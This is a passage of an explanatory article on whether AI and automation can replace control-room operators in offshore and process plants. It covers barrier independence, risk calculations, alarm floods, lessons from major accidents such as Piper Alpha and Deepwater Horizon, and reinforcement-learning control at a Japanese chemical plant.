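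| Operation | Operators have enough time, training and rest. Responsibilities are clear, including those of suppliers, and managers check how people actually do the work. | Someone is on shift. |
| Learning | People can report problems without fear. Investigators ask why an action made sense at the time and whether poor design led to it. | The investigation stops at "human error". |

Johnsen and Park also want companies to assess how ready people are to use a technology, not just how mature it is. A program may work well before its operators have learned when to distrust it.

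Their condition about time is the easiest to apply. They estimate that an operator typically needs between two and ten minutes to handle an unexpected situation. The evidence for these numbers is weak, because neither comes from measuring how long control-room operators take to diagnose a fault. The two-minute figure comes from the pilots of Flight 1549, and the ten-minute figure comes from a guideline that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour.

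Even so, the estimate matters for the separator with 30 seconds between its high alarm and its trip when the outlet is fully blocked. The operator gets two minutes only if three-quarters of the incoming liquid is still getting out, and ten minutes only if 95% is. If less is getting out, the designers have to allow more room between the levels or leave the decision to the automatic trip, so meaningful human control requires people to hand some decisions to machines.

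Software could also give operators more time. In Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, Rodica Mihai of the research institute NORCE describes a method that puts an automated drilling system into a temporary safe state when something unexpected happens, so the driller can work out what is going on before taking over. On a process plant, this would help only if the temporary state also stopped the level or pressure from rising.

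SINTEF's conditions are sensible, but it is harder to say how much safer they make a plant. The definition of meaningful control already includes avoiding accidents, so arguing that such control leads to safety would be circular. A better test would be to compare accident rates at plants that meet the conditions with rates at plants that don't. Johnsen and Park have no such comparison and base their conditions on literature, interviews and accident cases. They also cite aviation's safety record, but airliners are highly automated, so the record supports careful design of the work that people and machines share more than it supports human command as such.

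Many existing control rooms would probably fall short of what SINTEF recommends. When the Norwegian regulator audited alarms at most of the country's facilities in 2021–2022, only one installation received no remarks. This is a good reason to improve control rooms, but it also means that any comparison between operators and a machine should be based on the control rooms companies have now.

### What the unions want

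The unions don't all share SAFE's view that people must always have the final say. In Havtil's *Employees demand genuine participation*, Lill-Heidi Bakkerud, vice president of the union Styrke, asks for strict conditions on what companies can use AI for, based on detailed risk assessments. Bakkerud also wants workers to take part in the decisions and says companies can't leave the matter to the IT department. This position is close to Ludvigsen's and would allow automation that meets the conditions.

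Union representatives interviewed by Reuters in 2020 were also divided over remote control. Jarle Eide, Industri Energi's representative at Equinor, said workers had been sceptical at first but had got used to it. Ingard Haugeberg, the union's representative at Aker BP, was more worried about what would happen when technology took complete control, and said openly that the union did not like the prospect of fewer offshore jobs. According to Rysst, offshore supplements could make up nearly half of a worker's salary. Because jobs and pay are at stake, the unions' safety arguments deserve the same scrutiny as the savings that suppliers advertise.

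Their demand for participation has a practical purpose, because operators know about workarounds and faulty alarms that designers may miss. However, Bergh (2026), in *Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av nye teknologier som KI*, told a forum of unions, employers and the regulator that limited work was being done to put worker participation in AI into practice. Havtil's audits had found no clear improvement across the industry.

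Inviting operators to a meeting will not help much if they are afraid to speak. Berit Søgnen Sandven of the engineers' union NITO says in Tu.no's *Mange ansatte i olje- og havindustri syns det er krevende å si ifra* (2026) that nearly a third of offshore workers and about a quarter of workers at onshore plants report problems with raising safety concerns. Sandven describes this as pressure not to report incidents. An operator under such pressure may also hesitate to stop production, even with the formal authority to do so.

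## The case for relying on independent automatic shutdown

An automatic trip closes a valve when a reading passes a limit, whether or not an operator feels free to stop production. People who hold the third position want safety to depend on equipment like this. They assume that operators and control software, with or without AI, will sometimes fail. If separate systems can detect the danger and stop the plant, it matters much less whether a person or a machine was running it.

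Markussen and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in their December 2024 study for the regulator, Havtil. They start from the principle, which underlies Norwegian offshore regulation, that failures will happen however well a company designs its systems and that barriers must then deal with them. A company should make an AI controller as reliable as it can and still plan for it to fail. *AI on the fast track*, Havtil's summary of the study, repeats the expectation that this approach will continue to govern safety as AI is introduced.

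According to the study, human oversight will probably remain essential for the foreseeable future. But the study treats the operator, who can override the system manually, as one barrier among several, and a fairly weak one.

### From threat to accident

Markussen and colleagues use a bowtie diagram, which shows the causes of an unwanted event on the left, the event in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right stop it from turning into an accident. Here the event is an unsafe condition, in which an AI system has produced data or a command that makes the operation unsafe but nobody has yet come to harm. The table applies the diagram to a separator in which AI software controls the liquid level.

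| Part of the bowtie | General examples | In the separator |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Poor training, bad data, changed operating conditions, software or hardware faults, cyberattack | A new well brings in foamier liquid than the training data contained |
| Preventive barriers | Regular testing, checks on incoming data, comparison with another tool, limiting AI to advice | A conventional program estimates the level from the flows in and out |
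| Unsafe condition | A wrong result or command from the AI | The software holds the outlet too far closed, and the level climbs |
| Barriers against escalation | Manual override, independent control, shutdown, keeping people away, firefighting | An operator opens the outlet, or a separate sensor trips the inlet valve |
| Outcome | A well incident, a dangerous crane movement, a spill | Liquid reaches the gas system and wrecks a compressor |

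Override, independent control and shutdown work only if a person or another system detects the unsafe condition in time, without relying on the AI system. Markussen and colleagues expect such detection to be the main difficulty in many uses of AI, especially where a person has to do it.

### Why the barriers must be independent

An AI system may raise no alarm when it encounters conditions outside its training. It still calculates a valve position, which can look normal. A programming error may also trigger no alarm. In *Responsible use of AI i the petroleum industry*, Markussen (2024) recommends that software estimate its own uncertainty and warn the operator when it is high. But he distinguishes such self-checks from independent detection and says critical systems may need a separate monitor. A self-check that uses the same false level reading as the controller could miss the error.

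Manual override has a similar weakness. Markussen and colleagues do not accept it as an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI, whatever caused the problem. If the computer freezes, the override stops working too. Havtil therefore requires that people in the control centre can bring an installation to a safe state without using any programmable part of the emergency shutdown system. Even then, an operator whose only information comes from the failed system may not know that a shutdown is needed.

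A common cause failure, as Offshore Norge (2020) defines it in its guideline on safety systems, occurs when one event makes several devices fail at about the same time, without one failure causing another. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis, gives the example of two flow sensors with separate connections to the same pipe. The fluid can plug both connections for the same reason. The false density in the separator example is another such cause.

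A backup computer doesn't necessarily help. Marszal points out that the backup controller in a typical control system takes over only when the system detects that the first one has failed, so an undetected failure leaves the first controller in charge. A second copy of an AI model wouldn't protect against the model's mistakes either, because both copies would make them.

Complete independence is rarely possible, and Havtil's *The management regulations* (2010) calls for "sufficient independence" between barriers. Havtil's rules also let a shutdown system exchange signals with other systems, provided that faults in those systems cannot impair it. That condition is harder to guarantee against an attacker than against an accidental fault. An intruder who has taken over the control system can look for a way into the shutdown system, so the two systems' failures are no longer independent. A mechanical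 relief valve is not exposed to this kind of attack because it has no network connection.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements from a real plant. Suppose that level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, the operator fails to respond correctly one time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent and there are no other barriers, the accident frequency is

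0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. This method is called layer-of-protection analysis. In its terms, the operator has a risk reduction factor of 10 and the shutdown has a factor of 100.

Now replace the operator with software that uses the same level sensor or runs on the same controller. If that sensor or controller is what failed, the software can't be expected to correct the problem. It gets no credit, and the frequency becomes

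0.1 × 1 × 1/100 = 0.001 a year.

The software gets no credit for reducing risk because it shares equipment. Accidents are therefore now ten times as frequent, even if the software is better than the operator at everything else. Giving the software its own sensor, processor and valve could bring the frequency back to 0.0001, provided that it also succeeds nine times out of ten.

The standards would not let the company claim instead that its AI controls the level so well that it fails only once in 100 years, and such a figure would also be difficult to prove for software. According to Markussen and colleagues, a company must assume that a control function fails dangerously more often than once in ten years unless it has developed the function to a safety standard. The 0.1 in the example is therefore already at the favourable end of what the company could assume. The company would need another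 independent barrier, or a shutdown function that fails only one time in 1,000.

The operator doesn't always reduce the risk. If the alarm depends on the sensor that failed, it may never sound. And when the separator's outlet is fully blocked, the operator has almost no chance of fixing the problem before the trip. For that fault, the frequency was already 0.001, so replacing the operator doesn't change it.

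Common causes can matter more than either choice. Let c be the share of control failures whose cause also defeats both the operator and the shutdown. The frequency is then

0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 1/10 × 1/100].

If c is 1%, this comes to about 0.0011 a year. A shared cause behind one in a hundred control failures therefore increases risk slightly more than removing the operator does. A company that has to choose might improve safety more by using a different type of level sensor than by keeping or replacing the operator.

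### How much credit operators get

The factor of 10 comes from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, and its accompanying guidance. Markussen and colleagues report 10 as the recommended maximum for any barrier that a person has to activate. Under the guidance, a company can claim more only if it designs the whole chain to the standard, from the sensor and alarm display to the human response and the equipment the operator uses. Even a claim of 10 requires a documented response, enough time to carry it out, and training.

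The limit is a convention, and an operator with poor information may succeed much less often than nine times in ten. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes some practitioners who give operators no credit for reducing risk and others who credit them with reducing it by a factor of more than 10. In the worked example, the first group would calculate an accident frequency of 0.001 a year and the second less than 0.0001 for the same plant and operator.

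Kenexis explains that a company can also claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protective function in ordinary control software. The standard also limits how many protective layers that run through the control system a company can count in one chain of events. It can count only one if the control system caused the problem, or two if something else did.

Marszal illustrates this with a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the flame down to a minimum, and an operator can respond to a temperature alarm. If the flow stopped because a pump with its own manual switch failed, the company may count both responses as safeguards. If the flow controller failed, the company may count only one, because the alarm and the flame control both go through the control system that caused the problem. Turning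 down the flame wouldn't count if it used the failed flow sensor.

If a company wants AI and an operator to back each other up, but both work through the control system, adding the AI may therefore earn no extra credit for faults that start in that system. According to Marszal, more detailed calculations support the limit. Two layers that share only a central processor can still reach a combined factor of 100, but the shared processor prevents a third layer from bringing the total to 1,000.

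### What a trip can miss

The argument for automatic shutdown is strongest when a few measurements are enough to define the plant's safe limits, as level and pressure do fairly well for a separator. Markussen and colleagues explain that it may then be possible to argue that AI in the control system doesn't make the plant less safe, since the shutdown will act if the AI drives a measurement too far. They add that the AI should learn to stay away from those limits to avoid causing needless shutdowns.

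Automatic shutdown is less suited to slow deviations. A trip does nothing until a reading reaches its limit, and equipment can deteriorate while every reading stays within bounds. Several small deviations can also be dangerous together. Operators can't be relied on to catch them, because small departures from normal are hard to spot even for someone who knows the process well. Markussen and colleagues consider this a particular problem on plants that run with small safety margins, and AI that increases production could reduce those margins further.

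AI can also weaken the shutdown system without being connected to it. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use the results of AI monitoring to justify testing equipment less often. Hidden faults would then go undiscovered for longer. For a single device with a low and constant fault rate, the average chance that it will not work when needed is roughly

λτ / 2,

where λ is the number of hidden faults a year and τ is the number of years between tests. With 0.02 faults a year and annual tests, the device fails one time in 100. With a test every two years, it fails one time in 50, and the accident frequency in the worked example doubles. No trip limit would reveal the change.

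People can disable the protection too. IMCA, an association of marine contractors, describes a British case in which workers accidentally disabled the emergency shutdown system while depressurising a well. More than 1,000 kilograms of gas escaped, and the company, which had no suitable written procedure for the job, was fined £400,000. A calculation that spreads such outages evenly over the year would underestimate the risk, because the same work disabled the protection and released the gas.

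### When stopping is not enough

Shutdown offers less protection to a floating rig that needs its thrusters. Markussen and colleagues point out that a person often has to notice the problem and switch to the independent backup. If the backup is manual, the company also has to consider whether someone can operate it in all conditions, including bad weather.

This problem is constant in aircraft, trains and cars, whose makers develop critical control functions to such a high standard that safety can depend on them working continuously. Markussen and colleagues call this by far the most demanding approach, and say few people in Norway have experience with it. They worry that as automation grows, the oil industry is coming to need control functions of this quality but doesn't mandate them. Keeping people away from the danger is often much easier.

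Even where a safe state exists, reaching it can create hazards. Releasing the pressure sends a lot of gas to the flare quickly. Havtil's *§ 35 Gas release system* requires the equipment to do this without harming people or damaging the plant, and to protect its liquid separators against overfilling. The plant must then be restarted, and some hazards exist only during start-up, when staff are likely to be nearby. Needless trips therefore add risk as well as reduce production.

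After a full shutdown of the furnace, operators have to purge the firebox and relight it, and may have to restart other equipment. Kenexis says some companies try to avoid this by delaying the trip so that the control system can first turn the flame down. The delay is reasonable if the tubes can survive it, and they can often last many minutes and sometimes hours. But it makes the control system responsible for the first response again, which independent shutdown was supposed to avoid.

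### Shutdowns that people must start

Some dangers have no sensor that can reliably trigger a shutdown, so an operator has to work out what is happening from all the available information and press the shutdown button. Markussen and colleagues say that a company relying on this needs a detailed analysis of how the operator would recognise each danger without an alarm, and whether there would be time to act.

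The worked example looks very different in this case. The shutdown equipment still fails one time in 100, but now it also needs an operator who fails one time in 10. The chance that the shutdown does not happen is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The company can't count the operator again as a separate barrier, since the person who missed the problem is the one who should have pressed the shutdown button. Even with excellent valves, the accident frequency is therefore about 0.011 a year, or once in roughly 90 years instead of once in 10,000.

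For this reason, adding AI may require a better shutdown system. Markussen and colleagues suggest that a company using AI for control or advice may have to replace human activation of a barrier with fully automatic activation, using more types of sensor and more advanced logic. The cost of that upgrade belongs in the business case for AI control, alongside any savings on operators.

Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, still requires that people can start depressurisation manually from the central control room, and allows automatic signals as an addition. For platforms run from shore, such as those planned for Yggdrasil, the manual command has to travel from shore to the platform.

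### Where AI is likely to come first

Markussen and colleagues expect companies to use AI first for documents, program code and advice, and later in control functions such as lifting and drilling. They do not expect it in safety functions in the near future. The strict rules for developing and checking software apply to the independent barriers, while suppliers of ordinary control functions are fairly free to choose methods, computers and operating systems. Shutdown logic is also simple, and there is little reason to make it more complicated.

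This order makes sense where an independent trip covers everything the AI could do wrong. Elsewhere, the lighter rules for control functions are hard to defend, because they depend on a barrier that may not exist. Markussen and colleagues accept that the lack of independent detection should limit where companies use AI, and they want the industry to look for ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically.

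AI might provide some of that detection. They suggest that in the longer term it could also start safety functions that only people can start today, while people would still be able to start them. Suppose an AI detector also misses one danger in 10, but independently of the operator. Both would then miss one in 100, and the shutdown would fail to happen about 2% of the time instead of 10.9%. The accident frequency would fall from 0.011 to about 0.002 a year. If the detector and the operator relied on the same bad reading, there might be no improvement.

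An added detector can also shut down the plant on a false alarm. On a separator, this would usually mean lost production and another restart. On a rig that depends on its thrusters, an unnecessary shutdown could cause an accident, so the AI would have to switch to a working backup instead of cutting the power.

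## How well operators detect and handle trouble

The one-in-ten failure rate that safety calculations usually assume for operators is only a convention, and the case for replacing operators depends on how they actually perform. Most of the evidence comes from accidents. This evidence is lopsided because investigators spend months on an accident, while hardly anyone records the problems that operators notice and fix.

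### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's 1997 investigation found that a valve at the outlet of a distillation column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave by its normal route. The operators tried to keep the unit running, and about five hours after the storm, liquid overflowed into the flare system and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

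According to HSE's official figure, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Responding to an alarm typically takes at least 15 seconds, so handling them all would have taken 69 minutes of work, and the operators had 22 minutes between them. Alarm priorities helped little because the designers had marked 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority.

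The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) recommends that an operator get about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. Even if the Milford Haven operators split the alarms evenly, each received about 12 times the upset limit.

One fault can set off hundreds of alarms because each alarm usually watches a single measurement. When a pump stops, downstream flow drops, then the pressure, then the level in the next vessel, and each reading triggers its own alarm. These alarms are all correct, but most give the operator no new information. Engineers can add logic that suppresses them based on the state of the plant, such as turning off the low-flow alarm when the pump is off.

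Many control rooms still lack enough of this logic. Norway's regulator Havtil, called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) until 2024, reviewed 54 control rooms offshore and on land. PSA's *Ansvar, kompetanse og vedlikehold av alarmhåndteringssystemer i kontrollrom* (2022) describes floods of more than 500 alarms in ten minutes, twice the rate at Milford Haven. Many of the facilities largely met their alarm targets in normal running, but targets for upsets are much harder to meet. In a survey by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association that PSA cites, nearly half the operator consoles met the target for normal running, but only 2 of 37 met the target for upsets.

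Follow-up was no better at facilities with newer control systems. At some facilities, monitoring software showed the plant in an upset more than 80% of the time for months, which PSA took as a sign that nobody was acting on the reports. Some companies planned courses in coping with stress, but PSA pointed out that these do not reduce the number of alarms. In March 2026, Havtil again found inadequate monitoring of alarm systems, this time in the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field, according to Offshore magazine.

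Operators adapt to bad alarm systems by ignoring the alarms. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing from a British professional body, describes an Australian gas plant where operators routinely ignored 300–400 alarms a day. An explosion there killed two people in 1998. The briefing adds that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list and look for the problem some other way.

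Software has an advantage in alarm floods because it can read 275 alarms almost at once. But companies can reduce the floods without replacing anyone. At one petrochemical plant in the Energy Institute briefing, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%. A fair trial of software against operators would first give the operators a decent alarm system.

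The kind of automation available in 2026 would have had enough data to find the fault at Milford Haven. The valve signal was false, but comparing the liquid entering and leaving the column would have exposed the error. Software could then have cut the feed, provided it did not rely on the valve signal. HSE recommended screens that show operators the balance between liquid entering and leaving the column.

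### Piper Alpha

The British North Sea platform Piper Alpha exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that the disaster probably began when a pump was restarted.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a light liquid that separates from natural gas. During the day, the crew had taken pump A out of service for maintenance, and contractors had removed its relief valve for testing. They covered the opening with a metal plate and left the job unfinished overnight. At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that the maintenance on pump A had not begun, so they began bringing it back into use. They did not know that the relief valve had been removed under a separate work permit, which nobody mentioned at the handover. Condensate leaked past the plate and exploded at about 22:00.

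The control-room operator on Piper Alpha saw compressors trip and received a gas alarm, then several more just before the blast threw him across the room. He pressed the emergency shutdown button before leaving. This closed the platform's pipeline valves, but the fire later burst gas pipes beyond them. The diesel pumps that should have supplied firewater did not start, because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers from the water intakes. The neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into a shared pipeline for about an hour. Its manager knew there was a fire on Piper but did not realise how serious it was.

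No instrument measured whether the relief valve was in place, so better control-room software alone would not have prevented the leak. The information existed only on a paper form and in the day shift's memory. A modern plant could link electronic permits to the pump controls and block the start. The rule would be simple, but it would depend on someone recording the work correctly and nobody bypassing the block.

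Automation could have done more on the neighbouring platforms. Claymore's instruments and pumps were intact, and a system that stopped exports after losing contact with Piper would have reduced the supply of oil to the fire without waiting for a manager to understand the emergency. It could not have prevented the first explosion. It might also have been switched off, as the automatic start on Piper's firewater pumps was.

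### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig working on BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. A US presidential commission and its chief counsel used recorded drilling data to reconstruct what the crew had on their screens.

That afternoon and evening, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas by reducing the pressure in the well and checking whether pressure returned or fluid flowed out. The drill pipe showed about 1,400 pounds per square inch (97 bar) instead of zero, while a second line into the well showed no flow. The crew and BP's representatives explained the pressure away as a "bladder effect", relied on the second line and declared the test a success. They then began replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, which removed much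 of the weight holding the oil and gas down.

From about 21:00, the drill-pipe pressure rose when it should have been falling. At 21:08, the crew stopped the pumps for another check, but the pressure still climbed from 1,017 to 1,263 pounds per square inch over the next five and a half minutes. They did not recognise the danger. They were also moving fluid between tanks and sending some of it overboard, which made two of the usual warning signs, tank volume and return flow, harder to read. At about 21:30, they noticed an odd pressure and stopped to investigate. They did not try to close the well until after mud had started spilling onto the rig, about ten minutes later, and they sent the flow to an onboard separator that could not handle it. The first explosion came at about 21:49.

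The officers on the bridge saw gas alarms from one area after another. The rig's general alarm could have sounded automatically, but someone had set it to manual, and an officer sounded it only after the explosions had begun. Nobody on the bridge shut down the engines before they drew in gas. The crew's command to disconnect the rig from the well had no effect. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, eventually closed its cutting blades on an off-centre pipe and failed to seal the well.

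The data for an automatic warning existed in 2010. An alarm triggered by rising pressure while the pumps were stopped could have alerted the driller about 35 minutes before the explosion. The commission criticised a system that depended on the right person looking at the right data at the right time, and saw no apparent reason why the displays could not include better automated alarms. Software connected to the preventer could also have closed the well at that stage, when the preventer would have had a much better chance of holding it.

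The failed test is a harder case. Software could have flagged the 1,400 psi reading, but the crew had also seen it and had an explanation, which they might have used to dismiss a warning too. To stop them, the software would have needed authority to block the next step. But drilling produces many harmless changes in pressure and volume, so a system with that authority would sometimes stop work when nothing was wrong.

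Drillers still have to piece together information from many sources. Havtil reviewed 42 drillers' cabins in Norway, and Embergsrud (2026), in *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, describes some with up to five separate control systems and others with six or eight monitoring systems. Suppliers design their screens and alarms differently, and companies have done little to integrate them. Only 24% of the cabins used software to track how many alarms the driller had to handle. Embergsrud cautions that the recommended alarm rates come from onshore process plants and may not suit drilling. But most companies had set no targets of their own.

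### Snorre A

On 28 November 2004, workers on the Norwegian platform Snorre A were pulling pipe out of an old well to prepare it for redrilling. Gas entered the well, escaped through damaged pipe and came up through the seabed beneath the platform, which had 216 people on board. After investigating, the regulator called it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf. It found 28 breaches of the rules, many of them in how Statoil (now Equinor) had planned and assessed the work.

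Helicopters took most of the crew to safety, but 35 people stayed. They needed to pump in mud heavy enough to push the gas back down. Supply ships could not safely come alongside because of the gas in the sea, so the crew mixed mud from the materials they had left. They pumped it into the well the next morning, the flow stopped, and nobody was killed.

Gas detection and shutdown equipment could limit the chance of an explosion in 2004, and still can in 2026, but it could not stop the blowout because the gas was leaking outside the pipe that the valves were meant to close. Shutting down everything would have cut the power to the mud pumps. Somebody had to decide whether to run electrical equipment and keep 35 people on board with gas around the platform.

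Software could have helped calculate how much mud to mix and how heavy to make it. But people had to find the materials, prepare the equipment and adapt the plan as supplies ran down, which a control-room program cannot do. An unmanned platform would have put nobody in danger, but the well would probably have kept flowing until a rig could reach it or drill another well to stop it.

The same organisation had caused the blowout, and the crew were lucky that the gas never ignited. If it had, investigators might well have judged the decision to stay a fatal error. Snorre A is good evidence that people can improvise when shutdown isn't enough, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

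### Estimating the chance of error

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators will make errors in situations that have seldom or never occurred. In 2017, a group led by Norway's Institute for Energy Technology published Petro-HRA, a version for the oil industry. It adapts SPAR-H, a method from the US nuclear industry.

Analysts first define the emergency and study the plant and its operators. They break the operators' response into steps, look for possible errors and work out which of them would matter. They then estimate the probability of failure at each important task:

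P = 0.01 × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₉

The starting value is one failure in 100 attempts. The nine multipliers cover the available time, threat stress, complexity, training, procedures, screens and controls, attitudes to safety and management support, teamwork, and the physical surroundings. A multiplier of 1 means the factor makes no difference. Bad conditions raise it, sometimes to 50, and good ones can lower it to 0.5 or 0.1. If the resulting failure probability is above 1, analysts set it to 1.

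Take the separator with the partly stuck outlet valve, where the operator has two and a half minutes to recognise the fault and choke a well before the trip. An analyst might judge the task slightly complex, with a multiplier of 2, and everything else normal:

P = 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

A second analyst might think that two and a half minutes is tight and apply a multiplier of 10 for time, which raises the estimate to 0.2. If the screen also makes the fault hard to recognise, another factor of 10 takes the result to 2, which is capped at 1, or certain failure. The estimate for the same operator and valve can therefore range from one failure in 50 attempts to certain failure, depending on two judgements about the conditions.

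The estimates are also uncertain when analysts agree on the conditions. SPAR-H attaches a statistical distribution to each estimate, and for an average of 0.02, the 90% range runs from less than 0.0001 to about 0.08. This range is too wide to show whether an operator or a machine performs better when the two are close.

The usual assumption of one failure in ten is more pessimistic than Petro-HRA's starting value of one in 100. HSE's *Control systems* gives one in 100 as the best a company can expect, and only after exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. The two methods may describe somewhat different tasks, but a company comparing software with its operators could make the software look ten times better or worse depending on which method it chose.

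Human reliability analysis is more useful for comparing designs. If giving the operator more time cuts the estimated probability of error by a factor of ten, the change is probably worthwhile even if both estimates are wrong. The method helps less with accidents like Deepwater Horizon, where the crew misunderstood their situation and never began the response that an analyst would have studied.

### An experiment on alarm response

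Simulators let researchers give many people the same fault and count how often they cope. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people on a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed results from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25, so the experiment doesn't measure how well experienced operators perform.

The researchers split the participants into four groups. The first had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI adviser. The adviser detected the fault early, explained what it might lead to and listed the steps for dealing with it.

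Each participant faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed on a tank and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and a slow backup had to take over. The third was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. The participant could not repair it and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, after which a field operator was assumed to have fixed the fault.

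With the first two faults, people with the AI adviser reacted faster and restored normal pressure sooner than those with only filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. They also had better outcomes with the second fault. But the adviser did not reduce the error rate by a statistically significant amount for any of the three faults.

For the alarm flood, Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models:

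| Set-up during the alarm flood | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 31% | 45% |

In both models, people with unfiltered alarms did worst, and a direct comparison of the first two groups also found significantly fewer errors with filtering. The AI adviser comes third in one model and first in the other. The paper concludes that filtered alarms with paper procedures worked best in the flood, but that ranking depends on the choice of model. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment is too small to settle which setup works best.

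The researchers also tried to predict errors from data that a control system already records. The best predictors were the number of alarms and which of the three faults the participant faced. The time a participant took to first switch a control from automatic to manual did not predict errors, so a quick response alone is a poor sign that an operator is coping.

The Bayesian network classified 89.5% of cases correctly, but always predicting success would have been correct about 72% of the time, because about 72% of the test cases were successes. The network missed 22% of the errors. Errors and alarms are also linked partly because a participant who handles a fault badly causes more alarms. In the cooling test, an error meant that the reactor reached its very high temperature alarm, so an error would normally add an alarm to the count. The result fits what happened at Milford Haven, but it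 doesn't show how many errors a company would prevent by removing alarms.

### Is human error to blame for 70% of incidents?

Even if human error causes most incidents, that doesn't show that machines would do better. People who favour automation often quote a figure of about 70% for the share of incidents caused by human error, and some versions put it at 80% or higher.

Suppose operators deal with 1,000 disturbances a year and handle 993 correctly. Each of the seven failures causes an incident, and equipment failures that no operator could have stopped cause another three. Human error then accounts for seven of the ten incidents. Software that failed on 1% of the disturbances would cause ten incidents instead of the operators' seven, raising the total from 10 to 13.

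Suppose instead that the operators fail on 70 disturbances and equipment causes another 30 incidents. Human error still accounts for 70%, but the same software would cut the total from 100 to 40. Replacing the operators would be a large improvement here, though it would be a mistake in the earlier case with the same percentage. The decision depends on how often operators succeed, which a list of incidents leaves out.

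The figure also depends on whose errors investigators count. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Offshore Drilling and Production*, a 2016 review by the Ocean Energy Safety Institute in Texas, asks whether an error belongs to the worker or to the designer whose system made the problem hard to see. At Milford Haven, operators missed important warnings, but they had not chosen to give 87% of the alarms high priority. On Piper Alpha, the control-room operator had not removed the relief valve or written the permit. Replacing operators would not eliminate mistakes by designers, planners and maintenance crews, and would make the operation more dependent on the people who write and test the software.

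Companies already have some of the data they need to count operators' successes. Amazu and colleagues note that control systems log operators' manual interventions but that companies rarely analyse these records. A company could search them for times when an operator acted after an alarm and the plant recovered without a trip. It would still have to check whether the plant would have recovered anyway, and the search would miss problems that a field operator fixed before any alarm sounded.

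## How far machines already do the operator's work

Operators at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In early 2022, an AI controller adjusted the valves for 35 days without a break, and it now controls them routinely.

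The plant is onshore, as are the Saudi gas plant and the Japanese refinery where AI has since taken direct control of part of the process. Offshore, companies have tried an advisory tool, an automated drilling system and a control-room assistant that Equinor abandoned.

### How a controller learns the job

The ENEOS Materials column at Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the two valves with conventional control programs, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

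Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the AI, which uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

Trial and error on a running plant would be dangerous, so the engineers first built a simulator from plant data. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes a more automated version, in which software builds the simulator from two years of process records. The controller can learn only from what the simulator contains, so if no valve stuck during those two years and nobody adds that fault by hand, the controller won't be trained to handle a stuck valve.

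The software also needs a reward, which is the score it receives after each step. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls the design of the reward the key to the whole method in a statement published by Yokogawa (2023). A much simplified reward for this column might be

r = −(e² + w · s)

where e is the distance of the level from its target in percentage points, s is the steam used in tonnes an hour, and w is a weight that the engineers choose. Suppose one way of running the column keeps the level within 1 point and uses 10 tonnes of steam, while another lets the level drift by 4 points and uses 6 tonnes. The first scores −(1 + 10w) and the second −(16 + 6w), so the second wins whenever w is above 3.75. An engineer who sets the weight at 5 will get a controller that lets the level wander, even though the software has learned its task perfectly.

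What the software learns is a policy, a rule that converts sensor readings into valve positions. It tries a policy on the simulator, adds up the rewards, and changes the policy to increase the total. A valve movement can affect the column long afterwards, so the total includes later rewards:

J = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

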